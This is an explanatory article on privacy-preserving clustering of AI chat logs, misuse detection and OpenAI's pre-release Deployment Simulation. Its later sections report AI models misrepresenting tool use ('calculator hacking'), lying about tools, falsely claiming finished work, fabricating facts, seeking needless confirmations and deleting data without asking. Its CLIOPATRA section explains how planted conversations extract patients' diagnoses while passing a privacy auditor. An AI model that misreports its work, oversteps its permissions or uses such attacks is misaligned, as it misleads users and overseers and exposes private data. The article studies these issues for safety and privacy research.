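Each step that uses the conversations uses part of the privacy budget. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, clustering used 2 of the total ε of 5, and choosing keywords for the clusters, computing cluster sizes and building the keyword list used 1 each. Keyword counts get more noise than cluster sizes because one conversation can affect five keyword counts. At this setting, the noise typically changes a keyword count by about seven, so a keyword shared by only a few conversations can easily disappear.

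### What the guarantee costs

Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified, non-private copy of Clio on the same public conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured what share of the copy's topics also appeared in Urania's results.

| Urania setting | Total ε | Share of topics kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
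| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings, Urania lost 11% of its clusters but 36% of its topics, so whole kinds of conversation seem to disappear early. Liu and colleagues could not tell which kinds. They attribute the loss to the noisy clustering, which finds fewer usable centres as the privacy budget shrinks and puts some of them where there are no conversations.

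The remaining descriptions are vaguer. For a question about reading the last character of a file and converting it to another number format, the copy of Clio produced "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", while Urania produced "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". When someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy's label mentioned Russian language support. Urania's label, "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", was wrong, possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

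A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions still chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would rate Urania's less favourably, and I agree, at least for the examples in their paper.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. If one person has 60 conversations in the data, the limit on what the results reveal about all of them together is 60 times looser. An ε of 0.04 per conversation becomes 2.4 for that person, which still gives some protection, but an ε of 5 becomes 300, which gives none.

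Urania has since worked better on a larger dataset. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used it to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The total ε was at most 0.04, and no one read a prompt or looked at an image. Some of the resulting titles were quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

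The size of the clusters probably explains much of the improvement. The study had roughly 800 clusters, averaging about 2,500 conversations each, and noise that would obscure a count of 10 hardly changes a count of 2,500. Random sampling also strengthens the privacy guarantee, because nobody can be sure that a given conversation was in the sample. If a process with an ε of 1 runs on a random 2% of conversations, the effective ε for each conversation is about 0.03.

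The noise still prevented precise comparisons of some measures, such as how many adjectives people used. In the recreational category, Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. The study is therefore better evidence that Urania can describe known uses than that it can discover new ones.

Differentially private methods also tend to report one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which compares five of them. A company might learn how many conversations are about CVs and how often its assistant refuses a request, but not how often it refuses requests about CVs. Tucker-Ray and colleagues avoided this problem for their five main categories by reporting 21 yes-or-no features for each one.

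### The Imperial College audit

Anthropic kept Clio's layered design when it opened the system to outside researchers in 2026. Before publishing the clusters from their studies, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London. The specialists had two weeks to try to identify users and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more.

Anthropic first wrote a threat model, which lists the harms it wants to prevent and what an attacker might know. An attack succeeds if it links an identifiable person to their use of Claude or reveals something sensitive about them. It also succeeds if it reveals a secret about a small group, such as one local congregation, or a company's unannounced plans. The attacker is a competent outsider with access to public records, social media and the best available AI models.

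An attack can succeed without narrowing the search to one person. Anthropic considers it much worse to narrow a cluster to 20 people who want to end a relationship than to 20 people who like swimming. It doesn't count facts about large populations as a privacy harm, and it counts the recovery of a hidden number only if that leads to one of the other harms. For example, if a table describes 100 conversations and lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration.

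The Imperial College team identified no users and found no violation of the threat model. They linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained some distinctive wording from the software. The link revealed nothing about any particular user, but it showed that text from a conversation's source material can survive every layer, including manual review by Anthropic's staff.

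Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, change how it generates descriptions, and run the team's linking method on future releases. Higher minimums will probably be the most effective change, but they will also remove more small categories.

The result is good evidence that a capable outsider can't easily identify people from these clusters. But the team received finished data, so it could not test what someone might achieve by adding conversations before Anthropic drew its sample.

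### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied that possibility in *CLIOPATRA*. They built a local copy of Clio from its published prompts and gave it about 1,000 WildChat conversations, plus an invented medical conversation from a target patient. They repeated the test for 100 patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, could add conversations to the data, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the cluster descriptions.

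The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when it named a disease it was almost always right. The 65% figure comes from a copy that ran on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attack named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. Guessing from the facts the attacker already knew would have been right for about four of those 17. In a test with 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attack succeeded for only two patients in 100, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

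In a version of the test with five known symptoms, the attack succeeded on 163 clusters across four model families. The most worrying result is that the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top score of 5, on the grounds that the descriptions contained no names and that many people share an age, a gender or a symptom.

Those scores are defensible on the auditor's scale, which measures how many people a text could describe. But an attacker who already knows some facts about a patient wants to learn one more. Anthropic counts learning that extra fact as a harm in its threat model, so the published auditor checks for something narrower than what Anthropic now says it wants to prevent. A stronger model won't help much if it uses the same scale, and the auditor also failed when Annamalai and colleagues used a newer Claude model.

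They also attacked a version of Urania. With an ε of 25, which formally guarantees very little privacy, only 15–51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models. With an ε of 50, the range was 58–100%. Noise therefore helped considerably more than the auditor did, although at an ε of 50 it offered little protection with some models.

Anthropic argues that planting conversations is impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an outsider would not know when to plant them or what the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge amount of traffic, be placed in the right cluster, and pass both automated and human review. A malicious researcher could influence only the study's design, which Anthropic reviews closely and tests on WildChat first.

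Annamalai and colleagues reply that this makes users' privacy depend mainly on how hard it is to insert large numbers of conversations, possibly millions. They cite an Anthropic threat report as evidence that malicious actors routinely operate at that scale. They also argue that sharing the system with outside researchers and publishing the results gives people involved in a study the means and a motive to attack it. They think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the one that seems most likely today.

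For a typical user, I think Anthropic is right that the risk is very small. The attack also requires the target's own conversation to be in the sample, which an attacker can't arrange. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, the attack would fail 99.9% of the time for that reason alone. But this protection comes from sampling rather than from the four layers, which the attack shows can all fail together.

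The point about people involved in a study is also fair. Anthropic began working with its outside partners in February 2026 and sampled conversations from April and May, so the partners knew about the studies before those conversations took place. There is no sign that anyone abused this knowledge. Anthropic could still prevent such abuse by sampling only conversations that took place before it agreed to a study, except where researchers need to observe a later event, such as the release of a new model.

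Kairouz, who works at Google, is also an author of the Urania paper and the study on names, so much of the published criticism of Clio comes from people who helped build the alternative. Tests by a group with no system of its own would be useful, though this overlap is no reason to doubt the existing measurements.

### Privacy makes mistakes harder to find

Protecting users' privacy can hide labelling errors from an analyst. Urania labelled the question about Russian "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", which is a plausible category for an AI assistant. Liu and colleagues could see that the label was wrong only because they were using public conversations. In a private dataset, an analyst would see a plausible title and a count, and would have no reason to suspect an error.

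Differential privacy makes this kind of check especially difficult. Checking a label requires knowing which conversations received it, but Urania can't release a list matching conversations to clusters without breaking the privacy guarantee. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not inspect the private prompts, so they tried publicly posted prompts on their own photos to get an idea of what a cluster might contain. This is a sensible way to illustrate a category, but it can't show whether Urania put the right conversations in it.

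Clio's privacy rules also remove details that an analyst might need. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may hide important clusters, including some about public figures and organisations. If many people were asking for fake quotes from one politician, a cluster title without proper nouns might mention only political quotes, and an analyst could easily mistake the cluster for a harmless one about speeches.

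Companies often conflate the promise that nobody will read users' conversations with the promise that published results won't reveal anything about a particular user. Differential privacy concerns only the second, since it limits what leaves the system but doesn't restrict authorised staff inside it.

A company could therefore keep a formal guarantee and still check its labels. Suppose authorised staff read 500 random conversations and find that 40 have the wrong label. The company could add noise to that count before publishing it, with an ε of 1. About 97% of the time, the noise would change the error rate by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty would come from the small sample, which gives a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

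The main drawback would be the loss of privacy for the people whose conversations the staff read. Reading a few hundred conversations out of many millions seems acceptable, provided the company tells users that this happens.

### What safety investigations leave out

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops several of these protections. Tamkin and colleagues say that safety runs use neither the aggregation threshold nor the auditor, and that staff can trace results to individual accounts. Some staff can also open example conversations from a cluster. The paper does not list the instruction to leave identifying details out of summaries among the dropped protections.

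Privacy protections can hinder investigations of misuse. If six accounts are running a fraud together, an aggregation threshold could hide them. An auditor might delete a cluster because its description names the bank that the fraudsters are impersonating, even though an investigator needs that name. Anthropic also can't suspend an account without knowing which account was involved.

In place of these protections, Anthropic restricts the results to a few authorised staff in a secure environment and takes no automatic action against accounts based on a cluster alone. A user's privacy then depends on how well the company enforces its own rules. The Imperial College audit does not cover this, because the threat model excludes Anthropic's internal use of the system.

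People whose innocent conversations look suspicious have the most to lose from this analysis. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, used to flag requests for résumé advice by mistake. An outside auditor could check how many staff can open users' conversations, how often they do, and how many of those conversations turn out to be harmless. Anthropic could publish all three numbers without revealing anything about any individual user.

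## Using categories to find misuse

Anthropic accepts weaker privacy protections in its safety investigations because some abuse is visible only when staff compare many conversations. A request for twenty search keywords about garden furniture doesn't break any rules. If 300 accounts send nearly the same request in one week, one person may be running all of them, but a safety classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't detect the pattern.

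### Coordinated accounts

Tamkin and colleagues describe three schemes that Clio helped Anthropic find. In one, a spam scheme, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and their requests formed one large cluster. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated, and removed them.

In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. These conversations did break Anthropic's rules, so a classifier could have flagged them one by one. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because they were working together, which a reviewer could not have seen from any single conversation.

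In the third scheme, several accounts resold access to Claude without permission. Tamkin and colleagues give few details, but they report that a large amount of traffic from these accounts looked suspicious and that an investigation confirmed the resale. A reseller's customers can ask about anything, so the amount of traffic was probably more useful here than the topics of the conversations.

Clio compares meaning, so it grouped the schemes even though several used formats that a simpler search for identical wording would have missed.

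Clio can't tell whether similar requests come from a coordinated network or from many unconnected people, though. For example, thousands of students may ask about the same novel in the week before an exam. Investigators need information about the accounts to distinguish these students from a network. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

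Those accounts belonged to one of three campaigns that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies were using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Together they collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account, which a busy developer could easily reach.

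The prompts also looked ordinary. One typical example told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic traced these campaigns through IP addresses and other technical records. It says it now detects such campaigns with classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting", and does not credit Clio.

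The companies reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. It mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder. This would also make topic clusters less useful, because the accounts' conversations would cover many subjects.

OpenAI has had a similar problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that tried to extract the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to the operation.

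### Monitoring a launch and an election

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse but could not predict what they would be. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop. Tests before the launch had shown that this ability could help people produce and distribute spam. Anthropic therefore prepared new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts (Anthropic, *Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025).

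After the launch, Claude picked out conversations in which it had used a computer, and Clio grouped a large sample of them. Staff used the results to improve the safety measures and to act against accounts that broke the rules.

Topic clusters are not always enough for this kind of work. Someone who has Claude click a button on a website may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The two requests can be identical. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a second system that Anthropic built for the launch, which usually groups interactions by account instead of by topic:

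1. A model condenses each interaction, which may include hundreds of pages of text and images, into a few hundred tokens.
2. A model reads up to several hundred of these summaries from one account and writes a report on how the person uses Claude. The report assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions as evidence.
3. A member of the safety team reads the report. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random selection of others.
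4. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

A reviewer can learn little from one click, but a report on 400 clicks on the same advertisement would be quite strong evidence. The system can also flag harms that its instructions do not specifically cover, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives.

When staff compared a varied sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether there was harm. The account reports are harder to check. Reviewers opened the original interactions only if the report already suggested abuse, so if a report left out the abuse, probably nobody noticed.

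Each system can find misuse that the other may miss. Clio can find a group of 300 accounts even if each makes only one request, while an account report can connect many requests from one person's account. The report might also catch the man who spreads his search for a woman's address over three conversations, unless he uses a separate account for each.

In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's staff were worried about mass-produced misleading content, disinformation aimed at particular groups, and people impersonating candidates or election officials. Clio grouped the screened political conversations into clusters, many of which were harmless, such as "Analyze and explain U.S. political system and processes".

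Both searches mostly turned up misuse that Anthropic already expected. The election-related misuse was mostly ordinary campaigning. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful computer use that Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. However, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a type of misuse is absent. For instance, a single extreme case won't form a cluster.

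### Using clusters to test a safety classifier

Clusters can also show which subjects a safety classifier handles badly. Tamkin and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers this way on 500,000 conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024.

They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. A friendly chat about books is a 1, and an explicit threat of violence is a 5. They then calculated each cluster's average concern score and its flag rate, the share of conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. If both methods work, clusters with high scores should also have high flag rates.

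The table shows how this might look for five invented clusters:

| Cluster | Average concern score | Flag rate | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan family meals | 1.0 | 0% | Both see no problem |
| Improve a CV | 1.2 | 20% | False alarms |
| Explain tax policy | 1.3 | 0% | Both see no problem |
| Translate explicit stories | 3.5 | 10% | Misses |
| Write extreme violent role-play | 4.0 | 70% | Both see a problem |

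The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two columns rise and fall together:

r = Σ (x_j − x̄)(y_j − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_j − x̄)² · Σ (y_j − ȳ)²]

Here x_j is the average concern score of cluster j, y_j is its flag rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two columns. An r of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For the invented clusters, x̄ is 2.2 and ȳ is 20%, so r is 119 / √(8.18 × 3,400), or 0.71.

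The two methods also had a correlation of 0.71 on Anthropic's real clusters. Tamkin and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that the methods capture similar trends. But the table has the same correlation even though the classifier does badly on two of the five clusters, so a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with serious errors on particular subjects. The individual disagreements are much more useful than the overall figure.

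#### False alarms

Anthropic can find false alarms by running Clio only on conversations that the classifiers flagged and looking for clusters with low concern scores. This is more efficient than searching all traffic because most conversations are never flagged.

The classifiers too often flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications, conversations about choosing profile pictures, and programming questions related to security or networking. Tamkin and colleagues add that the classifiers occasionally misclassified questions about web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically) as hacking attempts.

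Some false alarms came from players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, who had pasted in combat statistics for their characters and monsters, such as armour and the damage from a flaming sword. The classifiers often flagged these as harmful, presumably because so many of the words concern weapons and attacks.

A cluster makes this kind of mistake easy to recognise. A reviewer might dismiss one flagged request about a paladin as a chance error, but a cluster of them points to a fault in the classifier that engineers can fix by giving it more examples of the game.

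#### Misses

Clusters with high concern scores and low flag rates suggest that classifiers are missing misuse. Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which its rules forbid. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster titled "write an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and only 31% in one titled "engage in unconstrained fictional roleplay with sensitive themes".

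The classifiers flagged 31% of the conversations in the role-play cluster, but the share of violations they missed depends on how many of those conversations broke the rules. If all of them did, the classifiers missed 69% of the violations. If only half did, and every flag fell in that half, then in a cluster of 1,000 the classifiers caught 310 of 500 violations and missed 38%. Someone has to read a sample to find out which figure is closer.

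A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted. Claude may have refused, or another classifier outside the test may have blocked the request.

#### Limits of the comparison

Claude assigns the concern score, so if Claude and the classifiers make the same mistake, the cluster will look as if both were right. The score also measures something slightly different from rule-breaking. The example for a score of 4 is a conversation about possible self-harm, so a cluster of people in distress could have a high concern score and a low flag rate. It would look like misuse the classifiers had missed, even though nobody in it had done anything wrong.

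Averages can hide violations too. If 90% of the conversations in a cluster score 1 and 10% score 5, the average is only 1.4. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters that averaged below 1.75 off their published chart to make it easier to read, so this cluster would not appear there. A safety team should look at the share of high scores in each cluster as well as the average.

### From a cluster to a banned account

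Authorised safety staff at Anthropic start an investigation by looking through cluster titles for likely violations, such as "incite hateful behavior". If a cluster looks suspicious, a small number of designated reviewers can open the flagged conversations and investigate the accounts. They then decide whether to act. Anthropic does not ban people merely because their conversations are in a suspicious cluster.

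Tamkin and colleagues say that acting automatically based on clusters would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight. They describe this as Anthropic's practice at the time, not as a permanent commitment.

Classifiers can act more freely on individual responses than on accounts. According to Anthropic's 2025 description of its safeguards, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can automatically add instructions that change how Claude responds. In a few cases it can stop the response entirely. A mistake here spoils one answer, which is much less serious than a user losing their account.

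Automatic bans would be a bad idea because they would punish innocent users. Suppose a cluster called "Write fake product reviews" contains 10,000 conversations. In Anthropic's 2024 review, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there, so assume that 300 are misplaced and come from innocent people. The other 9,700 do ask for fake reviews, but some of those users have good reasons. A teacher may want examples for a lesson on spotting them, or a programmer may need them to test a filter. If this is true of 10%, another 970 conversations are legitimate.

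That leaves 8,730 abusive conversations, so about 87% of the cluster is abusive. But people who produce fake reviews for money make many requests, while the others probably make only one. If each abusive account has ten conversations in the cluster, the numbers look like this:

| | Conversations | Accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the wrong cluster | 300 | 300 |
| Fake reviews for a legitimate purpose | 970 | 970 |
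| Abusive | 8,730 | 873 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,143 |

An automatic ban would remove 2,143 accounts, of which 1,270 (59%) would belong to innocent people. Even if everyone who asked for fake reviews were guilty, 300 of the banned accounts (about 14%) would belong to people whose conversations Clio had put in the wrong cluster, although 97% of the conversations in the cluster belong there.

Anthropic could spare most of these people by acting only on accounts with at least three conversations in the cluster. But an organised group with thousands of accounts could easily avoid that rule by using each one only once or twice. Human review is slower but harder to evade. Checking all 2,143 accounts at five minutes each would take about 180 hours, so a team would want to start with accounts that have the most conversations in the cluster or share payment details.

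Reviewers also need to find out who is really using an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the company's account would stop the attacker but also cut off the company, so it would be better to cancel the stolen key and warn the company.

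### How companies combine these methods now

By August 2025, Anthropic was using topic clusters alongside classifiers, account reports and a threat intelligence team. That team compares unusual activity with outside evidence, such as industry reports and posts on hacker forums. This means it can work out who is behind a scheme found through clustering, or discover a scheme that never formed a noticeable cluster.

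Investigations also lead to new automatic checks. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, having found them through automated safeguards and investigations. It concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones, and that how they orchestrate their attacks matters more. Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors. A taxonomy that ranked requests only by technical difficulty would now be a poor way to identify dangerous accounts.

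Research on ordinary use can also reveal misuse. When outside researchers studied Claude conversations in 2026, some of their categories described people seeking help with prohibited activities. Anthropic's standard practice is to pass such findings to its Safeguards team, whether they come from its own research or outside studies. Because the shared data is aggregated, the team learns what kinds of misuse occur and roughly how common they are in the sample, but presumably has to run its own investigation to find the accounts.

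Anthropic let the researchers see most of these categories. It altered or removed the ones that described how users got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. This is a reasonable compromise, though it keeps outsiders from judging how well the safeguards withstand the methods people actually use.

OpenAI's public reports concentrate on groups of linked accounts. For example, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two "clusters" that OpenAI banned in 2026. A cluster here is a set of accounts that probably belong to the same operation, not a set of conversations on the same topic. One cluster produced social media comments and images claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills.

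Many people sincerely hold that view and may ask ChatGPT to help them express it. A topic cluster would group them with the influence operation, and a ban based on the cluster would punish people for joining what OpenAI itself calls a legitimate debate. For influence operations, the topic is mainly useful for deciding where to start looking, and the evidence for a ban has to come from links between accounts.

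Sometimes the conversations contain only a small part of the operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. The operatives used ChatGPT to help run the campaign, but much of the centre's published material seems to have been original work by local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. That work would not appear in OpenAI's logs.

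Operators may also divide their work among several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that one Chinese influence operator did this. Each company then sees only some of the requests, so a cluster that would be obvious in the combined data may be too small to notice in any one company's logs. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers, which helps without requiring anyone to exchange users' conversations.

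Google and Microsoft also build taxonomies from users' requests, but their studies of image generation and office work cover ordinary use, so they show little about how either company looks for misuse.

Business customers may become harder to monitor. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes an arrangement for keeping logs with the customer, which Anthropic developed with a group representing large US banks and other institutions. They had to settle what data automated review can access and when a person may look at the logs. The arrangement protects confidential work, but if Anthropic can't pool the logs, it can't group requests from different customers, so an attacker using keys stolen from ten such companies could look like ten unrelated and fairly minor problems.

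## Using categories to test models before release

Monitoring can only find problems that users have already met. Before a release, there are no user conversations with the new model to examine, so OpenAI takes some of the many conversations users had with the old model, has the new model reply instead, and counts how many of its replies fall into named categories of bad behaviour. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation.

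Companies usually test new models on difficult prompts. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts set, for example, consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Such a set shows how models handle hard cases, but it is a poor guide to how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had perfect scores on the extremism prompts. In real use, however, their rates of extremist replies were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 respectively, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

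### Calculator hacking

The method grew out of "production evaluations", which three OpenAI researchers published in December 2025. OpenAI's research at the time found two deceptive behaviours in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model that reasons before it replies. One was asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task. The other was calculator hacking, in which the model did sums in its browser tool and presented them as web searches. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training but isn't what the developers wanted.

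A list of AI risks written in early 2025 would probably not have included giving users a false impression of where an answer came from. The answer may well be correct, and the false impression is the only problem.

OpenAI first tried the method on an upcoming release in March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, included forecasts for disallowed content and deception, with calculator hacking now a separate category. OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for large increases. It expected the real rates to be lower because the forecasts didn't account for safeguards outside the model that can stop a bad reply.

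### How a simulation works

The full method, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Software removes account identifiers and other identifying information from past ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then picks user messages at random, keeps each conversation up to that message, and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model, meaning the one that OpenAI may release, writes the next reply.
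3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix the grading instructions for every category. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it marks is the forecast.
5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real replies from the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

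Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and about 200,000 each were with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories, 11 concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern deception, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

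Suppose the sample includes the request from the woman who asked how to present the gap in her CV. If the candidate model tells her that it has rewritten the CV but gives her nothing, the grader should mark the reply as misrepresenting work completion. If the model invents a job for her and its reasoning indicates that the job is false, the reply counts as fabricated facts. If the reasoning doesn't indicate this, none of the 20 categories clearly fits the invented job.

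If she had attached the CV as a file instead of pasting it in, OpenAI would have excluded her conversation, because the system could not process attachments. The study also excluded business, API and coding-agent traffic, and people who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

Removing personal details can affect the results too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported a predicted increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing identifying details was causing false positives. For instance, if software has blanked out an employer's name, a grader may mistake the model's attempt to fill the blank for a fabrication.

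The simulation also covers only one reply. The earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model, and the user never responds to the new one. A model that slowly talks someone into a bad decision over twenty messages could look fine in each reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But those experiments concerned how often the listed failures occur, and most of them can happen in one reply.

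### How accurate the forecasts were

Across the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table gives five of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
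| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But it predicted a large fall in the rate of calculator hacking, which also tripled, so that forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

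Whether a rate rises or falls may matter more to a release decision than the exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change for nine categories across three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, which is little better than chance.

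Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. OpenAI emphasises the first group, which is reasonable because a forecast is most useful when something changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will be in that group.

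Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. OpenAI registered a first set on March 6, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on April 20, when the model was already out but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The published comparison uses the second set. The team later corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing against, both of which had favoured the simulation. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the results at every stage, but the study would be stronger evidence about forecasting if the March version had performed as well as the April one.

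### Where the errors come from

A forecast can fail because people start asking the new model for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance.

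Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that produced replies slightly differently from the live product. They have since fixed that software.

One way to reduce this problem is to simulate both models and compare the results. Suppose a failure occurs in 40 of every 100,000 replies that users see from the old model, but in only 20 of every 100,000 simulated replies. If the new model's simulated rate is 30, the best guess is that the real rate will rise by half, to 60. This works only if the simulation distorts both models' failure rates by the same factor.

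OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used this comparison to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also predicted a 10% drop in concealed uncertainty and a drop of roughly 30% in false claims to have finished a task. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. If 20 categories were tested and none had really changed, about two would still pass that test by luck, so one or two of these four predictions may be noise.

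OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. This undermines one of the method's main attractions, that anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. OpenAI says it will prioritise such checks in future. Keeping a working copy of the old graders and software until the comparison is done would be an easy way to make these checks possible.

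### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder. An agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and those files will have changed by the time of the test. Running an untested model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another model simulate the tools. If the candidate tries to read a file, the simulator writes what the computer would probably have returned. To make these responses realistic, OpenAI gives the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some services. A separate model is then given a real run and a simulated one and tries to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all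 of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the model could not tell the runs apart.

These tests use coding work by OpenAI's own employees, so the results apply more to risks inside the company than to customers. The simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, than from GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI then found increases of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can predict the direction of a change even when models use tools.

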